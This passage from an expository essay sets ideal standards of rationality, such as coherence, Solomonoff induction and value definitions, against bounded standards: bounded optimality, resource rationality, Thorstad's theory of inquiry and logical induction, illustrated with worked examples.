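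By this measure, the uncomputable ideals differ. Coherence gives usable guidance whenever people notice that their credences in a claim and its negation do not add up to 1. Kolmogorov complexity also gives some guidance, since a 60-bit program that prints a string is a shorter description than a 1,010-bit one, even if neither is the shortest. Solomonoff's exact forecasts are closer to the advice about shares, because someone who forecasts 0.7 has no general way to find out whether the ideal forecast was 0.7 or 0.4.

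Designers may still be able to use a criterion that their system cannot apply. Leike and Hutter noticed that Hutter's original definition of AIXI ignores rewards in futures that end, and they replaced the definition without running either version. But a criterion does not determine a procedure. Finding a good procedure requires accounting for the time and memory available, which is the subject of theories of bounded rationality.

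### Definitions of value

Value definitions such as MetaEthical.AI and QACI are meant to rank outcomes or actions, not to command them. A ranking can be correct even if nobody can bring about what ranks highest. In Vranas's example, it would be very good to outrun light and save the baby, although nobody has a reason to do it. In Carr's terms, a value definition supplies the ranking, while "ought implies can" concerns the circumstances we hold fixed. The principle therefore does not affect a value definition, even if no program can evaluate it.

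"Ought implies can" does affect the instruction to maximize the value. Suppose an AI has ten possible actions, and the values of two of them depend on whether Antihydra halts. As in Howard-Snyder's chess game, the AI can perform the best action, since it can perform all ten, but it may be unable to work out which one is best. The instruction still applies to the AI if "can" includes lucky choices, but it doesn't help the AI choose. If "can" requires knowing how, the instruction doesn't apply here, and a weaker one has to replace it.

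Several weaker instructions are always possible to follow. The AI could choose the action with the highest expected value according to its current estimates, or avoid any action it has already proved to be worse than another. Maximizing an estimate can lead to a terrible choice if the estimate is badly wrong about one action. Avoiding only the actions it has proved worse is safer in this respect, but may leave nine of the ten actions open. The value definition does not determine which instruction to use, because it ranks only outcomes. If the instructions have outcomes, one could ask which leads to the most value, but answering that would require evaluating the definition.

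## Standards of rationality made for limited reasoners

Theories of bounded rationality build a reasoner's limits into the standard it has to meet. The economist Herbert Simon started the field in the 1950s. He described how people satisfice, meaning they set a target and take the first option that reaches it. In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, the philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes two claims such theories can make. The weaker is that bounded and ideal rationality are compatible ways of assessing the same reasoner. The stronger is that there is only one kind of rationality and it depends on the reasoner's limits, so the bounded standard replaces the ideal. Thorstad leans towards the stronger claim but leaves both open.

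### The best program for a given machine

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed one such standard in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A program is bounded optimal if no other program that the machine can run would do better in its environment:

$$l^{*}=\arg\max_{l\in L_M} V(l,M,E,U)$$

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, E is the environment, and U is a measure of success. V is the expected success of running program l on M in E. Slow thinking lowers V because the environment keeps changing while the program computes.

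Suppose a delivery robot has two programs for planning its round. The exact planner takes 20 minutes to find the shortest route, which takes 30 minutes to drive. The rough planner finds a 36-minute route in one minute. The robot finishes after 50 minutes with the exact planner and 37 with the rough one, so it should use the rough one. With a computer four times as fast, the totals are 35 and 36.25 minutes, so it should use the exact one. The faster computer changes which program is bounded-optimal without changing the shortest route.

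Some program that the machine can run always meets this standard, because a machine with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many programs.

Small details of the hardware can determine which program is exactly optimal. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine some fixed number of times faster, its worst results on all sufficiently hard problems would be at least as good as any rival's on the original machine. But that number may be large, and the definition doesn't limit how hard a problem must be before the guarantee applies.

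Resource rationality applies a similar idea to human thinking. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths subtract the cost of thinking from the value of its result. In simplified form, the best method is

$$m^{*}=\arg\max_{m}\;\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\text{value of the result}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{cost of using } m]\bigr)$$

Thorstad gives an example of how this can explain an apparent bias. Someone's evidence makes it 70% likely that a distant tree is a pine and 30% likely that it is a birch. The best answer is always "pine", but people in such experiments tend to match the probabilities and answer "birch" about 30% of the time. They would do this if they answered from one relevant memory recalled at random. Recalling more memories and going with the majority is more accurate but takes more effort. The table counts a right answer as 1 and subtracts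 an invented amount for each memory recalled.

| Memories recalled | Chance of a right answer | Score if each memory costs 0.02 | Score if each memory costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.560 | 0.570 |
| 3 | 0.614 | 0.554 | 0.584 |
| 5 | 0.635 | 0.535 | 0.585 |
| 7 | 0.650 | 0.510 | 0.580 |

Using five memories is best when thinking takes less effort, but using one is best when it takes more, and the apparent bias then results from the best available method. A theorist who could freely choose how much effort to assume could make many different habits look rational, so the explanation is convincing only if there is independent evidence of how much effort thinking takes.

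### Standards for inquiry and for belief

Thorstad argues that limits on thinking matter for the same reasons as limits on the body. Nobody is obliged to lift a five-ton boulder, and walking from Oxford to London may be irrational when there is a train, even for someone who could do it. Similarly, a long calculation may be beyond a person's abilities or not worth the time. Since these limits mainly affect the process of thinking, he wants philosophers to study how people inquire at least as much as what they end up believing.

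On this view, heuristics (simple methods that ignore some of the evidence) are often rational. They save effort, and sometimes they are all a person can manage. They can even be more accurate than complex methods, because a complex method may fit accidental features of past data and then predict new cases badly. But every heuristic works well in some environments and badly in others, so it makes little sense to call one rational without specifying the environment.

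A good method can still produce a bad choice. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) imagines a traveler who books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, has three stars and includes breakfast. She may reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and then book a barely adequate one for almost $150. Simon called behavior procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, so many of his followers would call her booking rational. Thorstad instead evaluates the method and the booking separately, comparing each with its alternatives, and concludes that the method was rational but the booking was not.

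He supports this with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so their policy of checking only some may be rational. If a rational policy made every answer it produced rational, "10 cents" would be a rational answer. But people withdraw it when someone points out the mistake, which suggests that they judge the answer by a separate standard. This seems right, and it means that a bounded standard for methods is compatible with a more demanding standard for beliefs.

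Thorstad also answers Carr's complaint that the choice of which limits to excuse is arbitrary. He would hold fixed a person's cognitive architecture, meaning the features of the mind that stay the same over time and across tasks. These include working memory capacity but not an inflated view of one's own driving. He doesn't claim that the line is perfectly sharp. It may be less clear for computers, because an owner can add memory. Whether to treat memory as fixed then depends on whether we are judging the machine or the owner's decision not to upgrade it.

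Hughes, in *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, proposes a standard for beliefs themselves. A limited thinker should believe a claim only if they can reliably form a correct belief about it, and should otherwise suspend judgment. In one of his examples, a perfect mind would easily prove an undiscovered theorem, but Hughes could only guess whether it is true, so he should suspend judgment. In another, complicated evidence makes the chance of rain in Paris exactly 0.67745. He can't work this out, but he can judge that the chance is between 0.5 and 0.8, so he should believe that.

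Reliability needs careful definition. If theorem X is true, it is true in every possible world, so a person who just decided to believe it could never be wrong. Hughes therefore has to define ways of forming beliefs broadly, such as guessing at unproven theorems in general, which is clearly unreliable. He also has to specify what is held fixed when he says what a person "can" do, since with years of training the person might be able to prove X.

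Hughes's standard gives sensible results for the halting problem. Under it, we should believe that a program halts once we have seen it halt, believe that it runs forever once we have a proof, and usually suspend judgment until then. Antihydra is harder to classify, because a probabilistic argument suggests that it runs forever. Hughes doesn't say how often a reliable method may be wrong, so we can't tell whether that argument is reliable enough. His theory also does not yet cover degrees of belief, and therefore can't replace Solomonoff induction for a forecaster who has to announce a probability in every round.

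### Logical induction

Coherence requires certainty about every logical truth, so it offers no guidance to someone who is unsure about a distant digit of π. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for degrees of belief under this kind of uncertainty. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner who gives the sentence a probability of 0.7 must buy or sell shares in it at 70 cents.

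Every day, a slow process such as a search for proofs adds theorems to a list, the reasoner sets prices, and traders buy and sell. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, adds that this limit is not crucial. Stricter limits on the traders lead to cruder reasoners that need less computing time.

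Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings on day n under every way of labeling sentences true or false that fits the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if these possible values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit.

Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has spent at most $5 and then gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market. If the reasoner corrected the price after day 100, this trader would gain only $50 in total, and the reasoner could still be a logical inductor. The standard thus allows finite losses, whereas a single Dutch book shows that someone's credences are incoherent.

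Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this standard. For any one trader, the program can find prices at which that trader won't trade. As the days pass, it combines more and more traders into one and sets prices at which the combined trader won't trade. This works only if trades change gradually as prices change. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, and a trader buys one share of it at any price below 50 cents and sells one at 50 cents or more. That trader trades at every price. If its orders instead shift gradually from buying to selling, it neither buys nor sells at some price in between.

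Many guarantees follow from this requirement. Every price converges, because a trader could profit without limit from a price that kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents. The limiting prices are coherent and give every theorem a probability of 1. Logical inductors can also learn patterns long before proofs are available. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. The price the reasoner sets on day n for "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1 as n grows, even if running the program on that input would take vastly longer than n days. If no efficient method predicts the late digits of π, the reasoner learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

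The limiting prices also do at least as well as Solomonoff's prior M, up to a constant. To use them for predicting data, we can add symbols to the language that stand for the observed bits and about which the axioms are silent. For some positive constant C and every string x,

$$P_\infty(x)>C\cdot M(x)$$

The limiting prices' loss therefore never exceeds M's by more than log₂(1/C) bits, however long the data are. No such bound holds in the other direction, because for any factor, however large, there are strings to which the limiting prices give at least that many times the probability that M does.

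However, this theorem compares two uncomputable things. The limiting prices are only limit computable, but the prices on any particular day are computable, so Putnam's diagonal argument applies to the daily prices. For example, there is a series of sentences in which the nth is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A program can determine whether each sentence is true by computing its price. If the prices stayed at 40 cents, all the sentences would be true and buyers would profit, so the prices approach 50 cents. The reasoner never learns to predict this series, so logical induction is not reliable on every computable sequence. It guarantees only that no efficient trader can profit from its failures without limit.

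The logical induction criterion guarantees nothing by any given date. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we ruin its beliefs on day 23, for example by setting every price to zero. The same holds for the first trillion days, because changing prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether an algorithm meets the definition. A particular algorithm may do better than the definition requires, but they say that theirs has poor convergence bounds, uses its resources inefficiently and is "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Their algorithm also doesn't choose which questions to think about.

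Some true statements never reach a price of $1. If Antihydra runs forever but the axioms cannot prove it, the price of "Antihydra never halts" stays below $1 even in the limit, although every day of watching adds another step without a halt. One might want a reasoner to generalize from these steps and become certain, but Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that no computable process can approach beliefs that always generalize in this way, avoid certainty where there is no proof, and meet even a weak form of coherence.

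### Who chooses the method?

A machine with room for a 1,000-bit program can run about 10³⁰¹ different programs. If we limited their running time and knew the environment, we could in principle test them all and find the best. Bounded optimality can therefore turn an uncomputable problem into a computable one, but the new problem is still intractable. A designer can look for a good program in advance so that the machine doesn't have to, but the designer's time is also limited.

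This leads to a regress. In Thorstad's example, someone has to decide how much to save for retirement. Before deciding, they could choose a method for deciding, and before that, a way of choosing the method, and so on. Each step can take more time than it saves. If the delivery robot spent 15 minutes comparing its two planners and then used the better one, it would finish after 52 minutes, compared with 50 if it had used the worse planner straight away.

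Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to stop the regress:

- Barton Lipman (1991) constructs models in which the sequence of ever larger decision problems reaches a limit that includes all the levels, and the rational agent chooses the best option there. Thorstad doubts that a limit of infinitely many problems has much to do with the problems people face.
- Philippe Mongin (2000) looks for an action that deliberation would eventually lead to however many levels one adds. But he finds that there is one only if the agent would do the same thing whatever the facts were, which is usually irrational.
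- Jon Elster (1983) suggests that at some point one should stop deliberating and settle for something satisfactory. Thorstad replies that even this requires choosing a target and an order in which to look at the options, and a person can deliberate about both.

Thorstad himself judges each level separately. A method can be the best one available even if nobody chose it, so we can call it rational without solving the whole series. On many views, people face only the first few levels, because they can't respond to reasons any higher up. At the higher levels, doing nothing is often best. He also cites research suggesting that people regulate their thinking largely by feelings that arise as they think, without forming beliefs about their own reasoning.

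This answers the regress objection to the standard by showing that the standard can apply without anyone working through the levels. It doesn't help someone who is looking for a good method and has to decide when to stop looking. In some cases, though, an agent can avoid such a decision by accepting a known loss of speed. Suppose an agent doesn't know when it will have to act, and its planner needs a time limit set in advance. The agent can run the planner for one second, then restart it for two, then four, then eight, and so on. If it has to act at any point after the first second, its last finished run will have taken more than a quarter of the time so far. On a machine four times as fast, it would do at least as well as an agent that had known the deadline, provided that longer runs never give worse plans. Russell and Subramanian use a schedule of this kind to handle unknown deadlines.

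### Approximation can be as hard as the original problem

In *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011), Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij cite proofs from computer science that, in general, approximating intractable Bayesian inferences is intractable too. They use these proofs to reject a reply that defenders of Bayesian models of the mind often give to worries about intractability, which is that people only approximate the exact probabilities.

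Suppose coin flips set 110 switches up or down, and a final coin determines what makes a lamp light up. If the final coin lands heads, the lamp lights when the first 100 switches meet a long list of conditions, such as "switch 3 is up or switch 17 is down". If it lands tails, the lamp lights only when all 110 switches are up. The lamp is on. How likely is it that the final coin landed heads?

If no setting of the 100 switches meets every condition, the probability of heads is 0. If at least one does, the probability is at least 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%, because that setting is 1,024 times as likely as having all 110 switches up. We could therefore tell whether all the conditions can be met at once even from an estimate that could be off by 0.4. Deciding whether they can is the satisfiability problem. Nobody knows a method for solving it that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists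 believe none exists. Sampling wouldn't help much, because if exactly one setting met the conditions, we would need more than 10³⁰ simulated rounds on average before the lamp lit up once.

Recalling a few memories works for the pine because each memory bears directly on the question. Kwisthout and colleagues accept that brains might use sampling or similar methods. They recommend finding out which restrictions make an inference tractable and then checking whether the situations people face satisfy them. For example, the inference may be easy if only a few things influence one another at a time.

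The result is compatible with resource rationality, since there can still be a best method among those a person has the resources to use. But it undermines the common assumption that this method gives roughly the ideal answer. In the lamp example, every fast method we know of can give an answer that is almost as wrong as possible.

### What counts as success

Like both formulas at the start of this section, Thorstad's theory of inquiry leaves open what counts as success. He starts from a standard such as accuracy, knowledge or coherence and asks which available method best meets it. He contrasts this with the approach of the philosopher Robert Pasnau, who starts from the most perfect state humans could reach and asks how much of it to expect of people. Thorstad grants that his own standards could count as ideals of another type. However, they only determine how to judge particular methods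 or beliefs and don't describe a perfect reasoner.

This fits Carr's view that ideal and non-ideal norms share one ranking. Whether that ranking still requires the old ideals depends on how we can measure success. We need only a clock to measure the delivery robot's success, and we can check guesses about trees by walking up to them. We can compare methods for such tasks without knowing what an ideal reasoner would do, so the ideal seems unnecessary there.

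An uncomputable ideal is harder to do without when the environment is unknown, because the designer then has to compare programs by averaging over many possible environments. If the designer uses AIXI's universal mixture, the bounded-optimal program is the one that comes closest to AIXI's expected reward among those the machine can run. No general method can compute these expected rewards exactly, and a dogmatic prior would distort the comparison just as it distorts AIXI's choices. A narrower set of environments could make the comparison computable, but the designer would have to justify leaving the others out.

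Logical induction is defined only in terms of traders' profits, without reference to Solomonoff's prior. But Garrabrant and colleagues write that it is unclear what would count as a satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty, so they test theirs against a list of properties that others have proposed. These include coherence in the limit and doing as well as a universal prior if given enough time. Meeting the old ideals therefore still counts as evidence that the new standard is good.

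A bounded standard can also be very hard to meet. In his book *Inquiry Under Bounds*, Thorstad holds that an inquiry is rational only if nothing else the person could do at the time would be better, counting every kind of value. In a Syndicate symposium on the book, Z Quanbeck objects that this makes most people highly irrational inquirers, because someone reading celebrity gossip could instead be finding out how to do the most good. Quanbeck would add narrower standards, such as whether a method leads to accurate beliefs. Thorstad replies that the best option may be no easier to identify by a narrower standard. He grants that people will often fail to find the best option under any theory that requires it, but adds that they can often find a good one.

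Alexandra Peláez raises a different objection in the same symposium. Someone wasting their time on a conspiracy theory can still investigate it well or badly, depending on how they weigh the evidence. She thinks this shows that inquiry has standards of its own, apart from whether it is worth the effort. Thorstad answers that an inquiry can be good of its kind without being rational to pursue, so his theory is compatible with much of what she says. But if so, his theory doesn't replace every other standard for judging how people think.

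The claim that standards made for limited reasoners can replace uncomputable ideals is weakest for definitions of value. Bounded optimality takes the measure U as given. If U is a value definition such as QACI, the bounded-optimal program is the one whose actions score highest by a formula that nobody can evaluate. Replacing U with something computable would change the goal.
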